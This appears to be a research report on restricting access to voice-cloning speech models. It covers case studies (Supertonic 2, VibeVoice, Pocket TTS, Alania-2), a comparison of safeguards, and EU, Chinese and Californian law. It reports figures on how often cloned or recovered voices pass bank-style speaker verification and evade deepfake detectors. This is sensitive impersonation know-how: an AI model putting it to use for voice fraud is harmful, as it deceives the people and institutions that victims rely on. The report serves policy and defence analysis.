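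Moving from the EER threshold to the strict one cut the number of recovered voices accepted from 76 to 17, while the number of genuine recordings rejected rose from one to five out of 103. A bank could accept that modest increase in rejections, but the strict threshold would not protect it against better clones. In the WeBank experiment described earlier, 43% to 83% of the clones from three open programs passed a check with an even lower false-accept rate. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different speakers and separately trained verifiers. Still, an impostor who can choose any program would probably do better with one that can clone without a workaround.

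The acceptance rates are also per speaker, not per phone call. Kim averaged each voice's scores over the 100 sentences and compared the average with the threshold. A voice whose average is slightly too low may still pass with some sentences, so an impostor who can pick the best of many attempts might succeed more often than the rates in the table. Many voices scored close to the threshold, and raising it from 0.410 to 0.417 reduced the number accepted from 76 to 70. The strictest threshold is approximate because it depends on the six highest scores among 6,000 pairs of strangers.

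It is harder to tell how much protection Supertone gained by keeping its encoder private, because Kim didn't have the encoder and so couldn't make ordinary clones for comparison. If ordinary clones would score 0.45, withholding the encoder makes little difference to an impostor, but if they would score 0.65, it prevents most of the impersonations that would otherwise succeed at the strict threshold.

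The recovered voices were otherwise about as usable as the presets. A speech recogniser got 5.7% of the words wrong, compared with 6.0% for the presets, and an automatic naturalness score fell from 4.27 to 4.03. Results were worse for the volunteers' recordings, where the word error rate rose from 6.7% to 8.9%. Kim didn't run a listening test. The large frauds on record worked by deceiving people, and a verifier's score doesn't measure whether a colleague or relative would believe the voice.

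Kim did not test the voices against a deepfake detector either. A bank that uses one might block many of the recovered voices that pass its voice check, so the risk to banks is uncertain. But a detector would probably also flag clones made with the official encoder, because the same network produces the sound in both cases. The missing test therefore has less bearing on whether withholding the encoder prevents cloning.

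All of these results come from one model, Supertonic 2, whose small size made the search quick. Kim notes that few releases follow the same pattern, since most developers either publish the encoder or design the model to imitate a recording directly. Kyutai TTS 1.6B, MegaTTS 3 and VibeVoice-Realtime also come with ready-made voices in numerical form, but they differ in size and design, and Kim didn't try the method on them.

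Kim suggests several ways to make recovering a voice harder but tested none of them. A developer could publish less exact versions of the preset voices, or run part of the model on its own servers so that users can't compute gradients. The second option would probably be more effective, but people could no longer run the whole model on their own computers, which is a main reason for choosing an open one. Kim also mentions watermarks, which would help others recognise the speech but wouldn't stop anyone from recovering a voice.

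### VibeVoice: withdrawn after eleven days

Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS on 25 August 2025 and intended it for research. The model can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, each audio file contained a watermark and a spoken notice that AI had made it. Microsoft also planned to log requests to the model and publish quarterly statistics on abuse, but such logs can't cover people who run the model on their own computers.

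Microsoft announced on 5 September that people had used its VibeVoice model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the text-to-speech code (*VibeVoice*, 2025). In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft described the closure as temporary. The documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, now has "Disabled due to widespread misuse" in place of the installation instructions.

Microsoft gave no examples of the misuse and didn't say how many cases there were. It might have involved fraud, fake recordings of celebrities or something milder. Without those details, other developers can't tell which safeguard failed or whether a narrower restriction would have been enough.

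Someone had already uploaded a copy of the larger model on 4 September, the day before the announcement, as Microsoft's MIT licence allowed. By August 2026 there was also a version adapted for Transformers, a popular programming library for running AI models, and it still included voice cloning. A year after the withdrawal, the larger model was therefore still available and probably easier for programmers to use.

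Microsoft also withdrew less than its announcement might suggest. It disabled the larger weights, but the file list for Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* shows that the smaller ones were still on its own account in August 2026. Weights are of little use to most people without code to run them, but other developers had copied the code as well. The withdrawal therefore mainly affected people who relied on Microsoft's instructions and online demonstration. It may have deterred some casual users, but there are no figures on misuse before and after.

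A faster reaction might not have helped. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released the text model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. Developers therefore have to act on any doubts about a model before publishing its weights.

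### VibeVoice-Realtime: preset voices only

Microsoft was more cautious with its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, released on 3 December 2025. The model generates one speaker at a time and starts producing speech after about 300 milliseconds. Microsoft removed the component that turns recordings into embeddings to prevent users from creating their own voices. The model also adds a spoken notice and a watermark to its output.

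Microsoft said that preset voices reduce the risk of deepfakes and help the model start speaking quickly. Users who need a different voice have to contact the team. Later in December, Microsoft added experimental voices in nine more languages and 11 voices for different styles of English.

The terms of use forbid impersonating a speaker without their "explicit, recorded consent", including for satire and advertising. They also forbid imitating someone live in phone or video calls and trying to disable the safeguards. Microsoft can't see whether people who run the model at home follow these rules, so protection against misuse has to come mostly from the missing encoder.

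The real-time model's network can still imitate new voices. In Microsoft's own tests of zero-shot cloning, it scored 0.695 for similarity on a collection of English audiobooks, higher than the three older systems tested. As with Supertonic 2, users lack only the encoder that gives the network a new voice to imitate. Microsoft's *VibeVoice Acoustic Tokenizer*, a separate release from the same family, includes an encoder, but it is unclear whether it is compatible with the real-time model. If it is, users could use it to get around Microsoft's restriction.

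A speech model can still attract many downloads when its developer withholds the encoder needed to clone voices. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection showed about 649,000 downloads for the real-time model, which lacks that encoder, and 35,100 for the older 1.5B model. These figures count downloads rather than people, and the real-time model is also smaller and faster, so users may have chosen it for reasons other than its safeguards.

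### Pocket TTS: an access gate

In January 2026, six months after withholding the voice embedding model of TTS 1.6B, Kyutai released Pocket TTS with cloning included. The program's guide, *Pocket TTS*, lists cloning among the main features but doesn't explain why Kyutai changed its approach.

Kyutai split the release into two sets of weights. Anyone can download the set that generates speech only in ready-made voices. To get the set that can clone voices, users have to share their contact information and accept conditions on Kyutai's *pocket-tts* page on the Hugging Face website. The conditions forbid fraudulent calls, passing off generated speech as a genuine recording, and cloning a voice without "explicit and lawful consent".

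This is a mild form of gated release. Users have to read the rules and leave a name before they can clone a voice, but not if they only want to generate an audiobook. That could discourage a person acting on impulse, and it gives Kyutai a list of users to contact if it discovers a problem. It offers much less protection against a determined fraudster, who can accept the conditions dishonestly. The form also has no question about whose voice the user will clone, so Kyutai can't check that the speaker has consented.

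Others have since republished the cloning weights in at least two ungated copies. Kyutai's licence, CC BY 4.0, permits redistribution with credit to the laboratory. Whoever makes a copy can repeat the consent rule, but Kyutai doesn't learn who downloads that copy. A licence that prohibited redistribution would have given Kyutai grounds to ask for the copies' removal, although someone would still have had to find them.

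Even without such copies, a gate on one page covers only some of the ways people get a popular model. Kyutai's guide links to about ten versions by outside programmers, including some that run in a web browser. If a programmer packages the cloning weights with one of these versions, its users never see Kyutai's form. The guide also lists projects built on Pocket TTS, including one that lets players of the video game *Hogwarts Legacy* talk to its characters in their original voices. The list doesn't mention whether the actors agreed.

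## Which restrictions on access are recommended, and why?

The recommended restrictions range from a sentence in a licence to keeping the whole model on a company's servers. They have different aims, and a measure that protects a speech company from attack may do nothing to protect a person whose voice is copied. Most of the recommendations come from developers explaining how they released their own models, and few of them have tested whether the restrictions work.

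### Protecting a speech service from attack

Keeping a model's weights private stops attackers from computing exact gradients. In the view of Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, this makes every attack they describe harder, but each remains possible to some extent. Their review covers attacks on machine learning in general, with examples mostly from image recognition.

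Attacks prepared on a public model can also transfer to a private one. In the *TTS-Guard* experiments, they transferred far more often when the private model was a modified copy of the public one than when the two were unrelated. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private therefore gains much less protection from secrecy than one that trains its own.

A privately trained model may still contain public parts. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) describe a Turkish speech model whose weights their company, PatientDesk AI, does not publish. The model uses the unchanged audio encoder of VoxCPM2, a public model, so an attacker could compute exact gradients for that part. It is unclear whether those gradients would be enough to mislead the whole system.

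Keeping the weights private also gives some protection to the people in the training data. According to Hintersdorf and colleagues, access to the weights makes it easier to find out whether a developer trained a model on a particular person's data. Deleting the data from the internet does not remove what the model has learned from it. But private weights also make it harder for people to use the same technique to show that a developer used their data without permission.

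### Preventing impersonation

Impersonators don't need a model's gradients, so withholding its weights hinders them only if their alternatives are worse programs or services that check what customers do.

Keeping a bank's voice check secret does little to stop impersonation. Yuan and Duan (2019), in *Spoofing Speaker Verification Systems with Deep Multi-Speaker Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, trained a speech generator on about half an hour of speech from each of 108 people. They tested its output on two voice checks not used in its training. One accepted 55% of the synthetic recordings on average, although its equal error rate (EER) on real speech was only 1.75%. The other, a poor check with an EER of about 19%, accepted 68%. In one test of the better check, accepting fewer than 10% of fakes would have meant rejecting about 15% of genuine recordings.

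### Keeping detectors private

Yuan and Duan also tested deepfake detectors and concluded that they can be very vulnerable when attackers know their structure. The equal error rate (EER) was 0.47% for a detector the generator had no information about. It was 36% and 43% for two detectors whose structure was available to the generator, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

This comparison is weaker evidence for secrecy than it appears, because the detectors also differed in design. The unknown one was a standard design from the ASVspoof 2019 competition. The other two were slightly altered versions of a network that had helped to train the generator. They may have been worse detectors, and the experiment did not test the detectors on other synthetic speech, which could have ruled this out.

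The tuning experiment by Cui and colleagues gives better support for keeping detectors private, but it also shows that doing so offers limited protection, since the tuned speech also evaded a detector not used in the tuning.

A private detector can also reveal information through its results. If anyone can submit as many recordings as they like, an attacker can keep changing a recording until it passes. The operator can make this harder by limiting the number of submissions and giving a simple verdict instead of an exact score. Both measures make the detector less useful to a journalist who wants to check many recordings or know how certain a verdict is.

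### Alania-2: what a service can check

PatientDesk AI offers Alania-2 as an online service for telephone assistants and long narrations. Customers send text and receive speech but can't download the model, and Saygili and colleagues don't explain why. Safety may have been one reason, but the company also has a commercial interest in keeping the model to itself.

The service offers two kinds of clone. An instant clone imitates a short recording that the customer supplies. For a professional clone, the company trains a small addition to the model's weights on recordings of one speaker. This training takes about two minutes. The similarity scores below come from a test with four speakers.

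| | Instant clone | Professional clone |
|---|---|---|
| Speech required | 3 to 30 seconds | 1 to 5 minutes |
| Similarity to another recording of the speaker | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Customer must state that the speaker consents | Yes | Yes |
| Speaker must read a sentence live | No | Yes |

For the live reading, the speaker reads a Turkish sentence aloud in a web browser. The program chooses the sentence at random from about three million, and the sentence expires after 15 minutes, so an old recording won't work. A speech recogniser checks the words. The program then compares the voice with the uploaded recordings and requires a similarity of at least 0.45.

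In a test with 13 volunteers, this threshold accepted 0.45% of pairs of recordings from different people. Saygili and colleagues also report that it rejected 0.5% of genuine readings, but that figure must be an estimate rather than a count, because they had only 84 genuine pairs and a single rejection would have been 1.2%.

To stop customers from faking the reading with an instant clone, the service refuses to generate any sentence it is currently using for a check, but a customer could still use a different program. The instant clones' average similarity of 0.66 is well above 0.45, so if the check uses the same kind of encoder as that test, clones of similar quality from an open model would often pass. Saygili and colleagues don't report testing the check with synthetic speech or mention a deepfake detector. A live reading therefore protects well against a customer who has only the victim's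 old recordings, but much less well against one who already has another cloning program.

Instant clones have less protection. The company keeps a record of the customer's statement of consent, which could help after a complaint, but a fraudster can lie in it. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse". They also have no special rule for the voices of public figures.

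The stricter check applies to the better clones, but an instant clone may be good enough for fraud. In the WeBank experiment, GPT-SoVITS clones with a slightly lower average similarity passed a strict voice check more than half the time. The similarity scores are only roughly comparable, because they may have been computed with different encoders.

Alania-2 labels each response as AI-generated in the headers, the technical information that a server sends with a file, so someone who hears the speech on the phone never sees the label. The speech itself has no watermark. PatientDesk AI plans to add one, and to require a live reading for instant clones too.

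Requiring a live reading would exclude some people with a good reason to clone a voice, such as someone who has lost the ability to speak but has hours of old recordings. A service with this requirement would need another way to confirm such a person's identity and consent.

### Publishing a model that can't clone

Withholding the encoder leaves a network that can still imitate new voices. PatientDesk AI went further with Antalia-2 Mini, a small Turkish model that anyone can download. The company trained it on about 1,790 hours of synthetic speech in a single voice, and it cannot imitate any other. It has 7.6 million parameters, compared with 488 million for Alania-2. In a test on 495 sentences, a speech recogniser got 1.05% of the words wrong for Antalia-2 Mini and 1.44% for Alania-2. Antalia-2 Mini sounded less natural, with an automatic rating of 3.25 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for Alania-2.

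A model loses little by leaving out voice cloning if it is only meant to read plain text aloud. People could still try to retrain Antalia-2 Mini on someone else's voice, but using a model designed for cloning would be easier.

Some developers supply ready-made voices but don't restrict users to them. *TontaubeV1* (Cremer and Cremer, 2026) describes an open-weight model for English, German and five other languages that comes with synthetic reference voices. Users who just need a narrator don't have to copy a real person. But the model also accepts up to a minute of any recording, so the supplied voices don't prevent impersonation.

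### Licences and advice to users

Many developers publish a cloning model and forbid its misuse in the licence. In *AudioCALM*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) plan to do this with a model that generates speech, sound effects and music. Their research licence will prohibit cloning a voice without consent, impersonating identified people, and using the model for surveillance, harassment or fraud. They don't claim that these terms are "sufficient against a determined adversary", and think work on detection and on tracing the origin of audio is also necessary.

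In *StyleStream 2.0*, Liu, Lee and Anumanchipalli (2026) also plan a licence that bans impersonation. Their model changes a speaker's voice, accent and emotion during live speech, with a delay of about half a second on a consumer graphics processor. This could let a fraudster hold a conversation in another person's voice. They also promise a model card, a document that describes the training data, intended uses and known biases. It helps people use the model properly but does not stop deliberate misuse.

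Other developers leave the safeguards to whoever builds a product with the model. Arata and Kurihara urge these companies to consider watermarks, checks of the speaker's consent and limits on deployment. Cremer and Cremer more specifically advise companies to get permission for the voices they use, identify their customers, limit and log requests, disclose that the speech is synthetic where appropriate, and have a procedure for dealing with abuse. TontaubeV1's licence also restricts some commercial uses, and its developers say that it is not an open-source licence.

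This advice is sensible for a company that runs a service, but it has little effect on someone who clones voices at home, because that person is both the user and the operator and nobody else checks what they do. Licence terms have a similar weakness, since someone willing to commit fraud is unlikely to worry about breaking a licence.

Licences are more useful against companies with a reputation and assets to lose. They can discourage a business from selling an impersonation tool and give the developer grounds to object if one does. None of these four teams reports testing whether its terms or advice change what people do.

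### Access by application

Researchers sometimes control access to cloned speech as well as to the models that produce it. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models can tell who is speaking in a conversation. To train a better model, they replaced some sentences in recordings of real conversations with the same words in another person's cloned voice. The resulting collection has about 20,000 clips, some of them partly synthetic.

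Lee and colleagues publish their code and annotations, but give the synthetic audio only to approved researchers for non-commercial work. The speakers had not agreed to have their voices cloned, and Lee and colleagues argue that the licence of a speech collection is not consent to cloning. They also point out that removing names does not make a recording anonymous, because people may recognise the voice.

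Applicants have to provide their identity, institution and intended use, and sign an agreement not to redistribute the audio, impersonate the speakers or use the cloned voices in a product. Lee and colleagues can withdraw access from anyone who breaks the agreement. Speakers can ask to have their voices removed from future versions.

This is stricter than Kyutai's form for Pocket TTS, because an applicant has to give a reason and wait for approval, and an institution may face consequences if its researcher breaks the agreement. But withdrawing access does not delete files already saved, and restricting the audio afterwards does not make up for the speakers' lack of consent. The restriction also protects only this collection. Other people can still use VoxCPM2 and IndexTTS 2, the models Lee and colleagues used to clone the voices.

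Developers could use the same procedure for model weights. It would suit an experimental model with a few dozen users, but not one as popular as VibeVoice-Realtime, because nobody could carefully review hundreds of thousands of applications. Approval would probably also favour universities over independent programmers.

### The case for openness

One argument for openness is that detector developers can use open models to generate their own training material. A company with a closed model could give them samples instead, but this would meet only part of the need, because the samples would not show how the speech changes after someone fine-tunes the model or tunes it against a detector. AudioCALM's developers rely on detection to make up for the limits of their licence, so they have a reason to give detector developers access.

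Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims and look for flaws. Arata and Kurihara published their model so that others could reproduce their results and study speech generation in several languages. Outsiders can also test some properties of a closed model. Saygili and colleagues published the program and results from their comparison of 15 speech systems, including their own. But customers of an online service can't examine the weights and may not notice when the model changes. PatientDesk AI replaced the version of Alania-2 described in its report the same month it was released.

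Running a model locally can protect privacy. Liu, Lee and Anumanchipalli list voice anonymisation among the uses of StyleStream 2.0. A person who wants to hide their voice from an audience can convert it on their own computer, whereas an online service would have to receive the real voice. PatientDesk AI keeps customers' voice data in the European Union and deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training a professional clone, but customers have to trust the company to do so.

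Accessibility is a weaker argument for unrestricted cloning than it may seem. Liu, Luo and colleagues mention speech for assistive devices as a benefit of AudioCALM, but a screen reader works with a preset voice, which a model as small as Antalia-2 Mini could provide. Cloning matters most to people who are losing their speech and want to keep their own voice. They may prefer a model that keeps working if a company closes its service, but they could also use a service with a suitable consent check.

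The benefits of open models for research are easier to demonstrate. Lee and colleagues tested their model on pairs of recordings with identical words, where changing the speaker also changed the correct answer. The model got both recordings right in 60% of pairs when trained with the swapped voices, and in 43% when trained without them. Open models also help with languages that have less recorded speech. VoxCPM2 generated 90% of the speech used to train Alania-2, because there were too few good Turkish recordings.

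Hintersdorf and colleagues report that GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others called for more support for open-source AI while the European Union was preparing its AI Act. GitHub and Hugging Face host open software and models, so they have an interest in the outcome. The appeal concerned AI as a whole and does not settle whether voice cloning needs stricter treatment.

### Does withholding one model make a difference?

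Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds, given what people can already do. According to the marginal-risk argument, if good cloning models are already public, withholding another changes little because impersonators will use the public ones, while honest users lose the benefits of the withheld model.

Someone unwilling to give PatientDesk AI a false statement to get Alania-2 can instead download VoxCPM2, which also speaks Turkish. In the company's tests, VoxCPM2 was about as easy to understand as Alania-2 and sounded slightly more natural. A version the company had trained further on Turkish speech was also much better at producing Turkish in a voice copied from an English recording, with a similarity of 0.64 compared with 0.41. Withholding Alania-2 therefore does not prevent Turkish voice cloning, although a fraudster may find an online service more convenient.

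The argument depends on how good the alternatives are. The number of frauds that withholding a model prevents is roughly

prevented = N × (s − f × r)

where N is the number of attempts people would make with the model, s is their success rate, f is the share of attempts that people would still make with another program, and r is the success rate with that program. Suppose there would be 1,000 attempts, of which 10% would succeed. If people would still make 98% of them with a program that succeeds 9.5% of the time, withholding the model prevents about 7 of the 100 frauds. If the alternative is harder to use and less convincing, so that f is 80% and r is 4%, it prevents 68. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

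The best alternative also depends on the language. Arata and Kurihara compared T5Gemma-TTS with other open cloning models on 100 sentences per language. The table shows how similar the clones were to the real speaker and what share of the text a speech recogniser got wrong, measured in characters for Japanese and words for German.

| Model | Japanese: similarity | Japanese: errors | German: similarity | German: errors |
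|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5Gemma-TTS | 0.68 | 13% | 0.54 | 45% |
| XTTS v2 | 0.62 | 18% | 0.72 | 6% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 0.50 | 21% | 0.51 | 73% |
| F5-TTS | 0.64 | 114% | 0.81 | 58% |

In Japanese, T5Gemma-TTS produced somewhat closer clones than the other three models. In German, which was not in its training data, it added nothing to what XTTS v2 could already do. A developer who relies on the marginal-risk argument should therefore compare the model with existing ones in each language, not only in English. The comparison should also cover new abilities, such as StyleStream 2.0's live conversion, because a model can add risk without producing closer clones.

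Small improvements in quality may matter too. In a blind test by Cremer and Cremer, 40 listeners preferred TontaubeV1's pauses, emphasis and rhythm to those of another downloadable model, Fish Audio S2 Pro, in 70% of comparisons. The test used passages from books, so it doesn't show that TontaubeV1 would deceive more people on the phone. But listeners often judge speech by its rhythm and emotion, so the same improvement could help a fraudster.

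A public model also reduces the computing needed to build the next one, which a count of the programs available to impersonators today would miss. Training Alania-2 took about 210 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. At the speed Saygili and colleagues report, VoxCPM2 would have needed roughly another 200 hours on a single H100 to generate the synthetic speech in Alania-2's main training set, not counting clips the company discarded. These two steps together amount to a small fraction of the processor time that went into ZONOS3-Mini, although that model covers many more languages.

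Applying the argument to one release at a time is also a problem, because developers who each truthfully point to models that others have published can together still make cloning much better and easier within a few years. A developer can publish withheld weights later but can't recall published ones. This is a good reason to be careful with a model that is clearly ahead of the public alternatives, but a much weaker reason to withhold one that only matches them.

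### What each measure hinders

The table assumes that comparable cloning models remain public. "Tuning against detectors" means changing a speech generator until detectors accept its output as real.

| Measure | Attacks that use the model's weights | Impersonation | Tuning against detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service-only access | Prevents exact gradients; attacks from related public models may still work | Lets the company check and block customers; they can switch to an open model | Prevents customers from retraining this generator |
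| Withheld encoder | Prevents exact gradients through the encoder only | Makes cloning harder and often less accurate | Little effect |
| Model trained on one preset voice | Little effect | Prevents cloning unless someone retrains the model | Little effect |
| Identity check before download | Little effect once someone shares a copy | Discourages casual misuse; copies avoid the check | Little effect |
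| Licence that forbids impersonation | No technical effect | May deter companies, but hardly any fraudsters | No technical effect |
| Customer's statement of consent | No effect | Creates a record; a fraudster can lie | No effect |
| Live reading by the speaker | No effect | Hinders cloning from old recordings; synthetic readings may pass | No effect |
| Limits on requests, with logs | Little effect on attacks prepared elsewhere | Slows large-scale misuse and helps investigators | Slows repeated testing if the detector's operator applies them |
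| Private detector parameters | No effect on the speech model | Helps indirectly if the detector stays reliable | Prevents exact gradients; tuning on similar detectors may still work |
| Controlled access to cloned speech | No effect | Limits reuse of those speakers' cloned voices | Little effect; may also slow detector research |

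## What does the law require of those who publish or host these models?

As of December 2026, publishing voice-cloning weights is not in itself illegal in the European Union, China or the United States. The EU requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic speech even when the system is open source, but weights published alone may not count as a system. China places most duties on online services and users. California regulates providers with more than a million monthly users, and from January 2027 it will also regulate websites that offer models for download.

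| Rule | Applies from | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| China: protection of a person's voice | 1 January 2021 | Everyone |
| China: deep-synthesis rules | 10 January 2023 | Online services, their technical suppliers, users |
| China: labelling rules | 1 September 2025 | Online services, platforms, users |
| EU: marking of synthetic audio | 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI systems |
| EU: the same, for systems already on the market by then | 2 December 2026 | Providers of AI systems |
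| EU: ban on intimate audio without consent | 2 December 2026 | Providers and users |
| California: disclosures in generated audio | 2 August 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users |
| California: hosting of models | 1 January 2027 | Websites that offer code or weights for download |

### The European duty to mark synthetic speech

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. According to the European Commission, the marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given its cost and the state of the art. A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if they offer the system there, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made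 to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, the people and organisations that use a system, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, unless they are using the system for a purely personal, non-professional activity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers four extra months, until 2 December, to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. The delay could apply to Kyutai's Pocket TTS, released in January, but not to ZONOS3-Mini, released in November.

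Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

### Open-source licences and bare weights

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but explicitly not from Article 50, so these systems must still mark their output. *Open Source and AI*, by the French open-source consultancy inno3, starts from the Act's exclusion of free and open systems, though it qualifies this. The law firm William Fry and the legal publisher Conventus Law instead stress that such systems remain fully subject to Article 50.

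It is less clear whether a file of weights is a system. Recital 97 of the Act, quoted by Open Future (2025), states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that a model becomes a system when somebody combines it with other components, such as a user interface. On that reading, a developer who publishes only weights has no duty under Article 50(2), but one who publishes a browser version, as Zyphra did with ZONOS3-Mini, probably has. The duty is less certain for a developer who publishes weights with a short program that runs them.

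The Act also regulates general-purpose models directly, but most speech models probably don't qualify. The European Commission uses a guideline of more than 10²³ training operations, together with the ability to generate language as text or audio. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. ZONOS3-Mini's 6,700 processor-hours therefore amount to at most

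6,700 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 2.4 × 10²²

operations, about a quarter of the threshold. A larger speech model might still fall outside the definition because it performs only one task. The guide for developers lists a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations among its examples of models that are too specialised.

The marking duty would not apply to a publisher even if its model were general-purpose. William Fry reports that the Commission's guidelines only encourage providers of such models to build in marking. Publishers of other open-source components have even lighter duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89*, the law should not make them responsible towards companies that build on their work, though it should encourage them to document it.

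A hobbyist or university may have another defence, because the Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Free distribution can be commercial, for example when a company publishes a model to attract customers to its paid service, but a student's project may not be.

The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July 2026. They were to apply only after formal adoption in all languages, according to *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (European Commission, 2026). *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), a page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers translations. Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference. But the guidelines do not bind the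 courts, which will ultimately decide whether published weights are an AI system.

### The code of practice on marking

The European Commission published a voluntary code for providers on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission explains that providers who release a system free of charge can also sign. Faegre Drinker reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board judged the code adequate in July. But signing it does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies, and the code cannot extend the marking duty to publishers the Act does not cover.

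Signatories use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signed metadata suits a hosted service better than an open model. A service can keep its signing key secret on its own servers, but if an open model's program contains the key, everyone who downloads the program has it. They could use it to sign other recordings, or skip the signature.

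A draft of the code went further on models. According to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, providers of generative models were expected to implement marking themselves and could do so at the model level. For an open-weight speech model, the natural way would be to embed a watermark in the weights of the vocoder or codec decoder.

### A ban that may matter more to model publishers

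Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned certain systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The ban covers audio of a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", and the person's voice can make the material realistic.

The ban applies to a provider if the system is intended to produce such material. It also applies if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce the material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. These measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. If someone circumvents the safeguards, the provider's response must be reasonable given how they distribute the system, and the regulation lists open-source release as one case to consider.

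An open cloning model that reads any text in any voice could meet the second test. IndexTTS refused none of the abusive sentences in the experiment described earlier. But it is unclear whether a sexual sentence in a cloned voice is enough, or whether the recording must appear to capture sexual activity. The phrase "significant technical modification" may also matter, because a developer whose model can't clone new voices without retraining has a better defence than one whose filter anyone can switch off. The ban therefore gives developers a legal reason to withhold the reference encoder.

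Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, much more than for a missing watermark.

### China: duties for services and users

China's Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services explicitly cover text-to-speech and voice conversion when they are used to provide an online service in mainland China. The service must verify its users' identities, keep logs, and clearly label imitated voices that could mislead the public. If it lets users edit a person's voice, it must also prompt those users to inform that person and obtain separate consent. This last duty also applies to "technical supporters", the organisations and individuals that supply technology to such services.

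A developer who supplies a cloning model to a particular service under contract fits that description. It is less clear whether the description also covers someone who uploads weights and has no contact with the services that use them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, do not apply to developers and researchers who don't offer a generative service to the public in mainland China.

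The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content specify two kinds of label, one that people can hear or see and one hidden in the file's metadata. For speech, the first can be a spoken notice, a short rhythm or an on-screen warning. The accompanying national standard sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The hidden label identifies the service. A user can ask for audio without the audible label, but the service must first explain the user's duty to label it and then keep a record for at least six months.

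Users must declare synthetic content when they publish it. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. App stores must ask whether an app generates synthetic content and check its labelling, but the measures don't mention websites that host model weights.

The Civil Code protects a person's voice whether or not the speech carries a label. Article 1023 extends the rules on a person's portrait to their voice, so copying or publishing a recognisable voice generally requires consent. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied this to synthetic speech. A media company had given a voice actor's recordings to a software company, which turned them into a text-to-speech product. The court held that owning the recordings did not entitle the media company to license an AI version of the voice, and ordered the two companies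 to pay 250,000 yuan. Businesses that had resold or used the product without fault did not have to pay damages.

That judgment creates a clear risk for a developer who publishes a preset voice without the speaker's consent. It is less useful against the publisher of a general cloning model, who may never have had a recording of the victim.

### California: very large providers, then hosts

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) covers anyone who creates a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has over a million monthly visitors or users. A later bill, AB 853, delayed the law's effective date from January to 2 August 2026.

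Covered providers must place a hidden disclosure in generated audio, offer users a visible or audible one, and provide a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The disclosures must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts separately, according to Terms.Law (2026). A violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost $150,000.

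The threshold of a million monthly users suits online services, which can count their users. The publisher of a downloadable model usually can't, because a download may never be run or may serve thousands of people through someone else's app. Download counts, such as VibeVoice-Realtime's 649,000, therefore don't show whether a model exceeds the threshold.

Covered providers who license their system must also require licensees to keep its ability to add the hidden disclosure. A provider who learns that a licensee has removed that ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This is hard to reconcile with open-source licences. Apache 2.0, the licence of ZONOS3-Mini, grants users irrevocable rights. A developer who passed the million-user threshold would probably need a different licence.

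From 1 January 2027, the law will also apply to hosting platforms. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a hosting platform is a website or application that lets Californians download a generative system's source code or weights, whether or not it charges for them. Hugging Face fits this definition. The California Legislature's *AB 853* prohibits such platforms from knowingly offering a system that does not place the disclosures.

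As worded, the ban could cover every generative system. A platform would then have to block Californians from downloading any speech model it knows lacks such a mark, including one from a student, and California's hosting rule would be the broadest restriction on open speech models described here. But the disclosure rules bind only providers above the million-user threshold, so the ban may cover only their systems, in which case it would change very little.

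### Other American law on cloned voices

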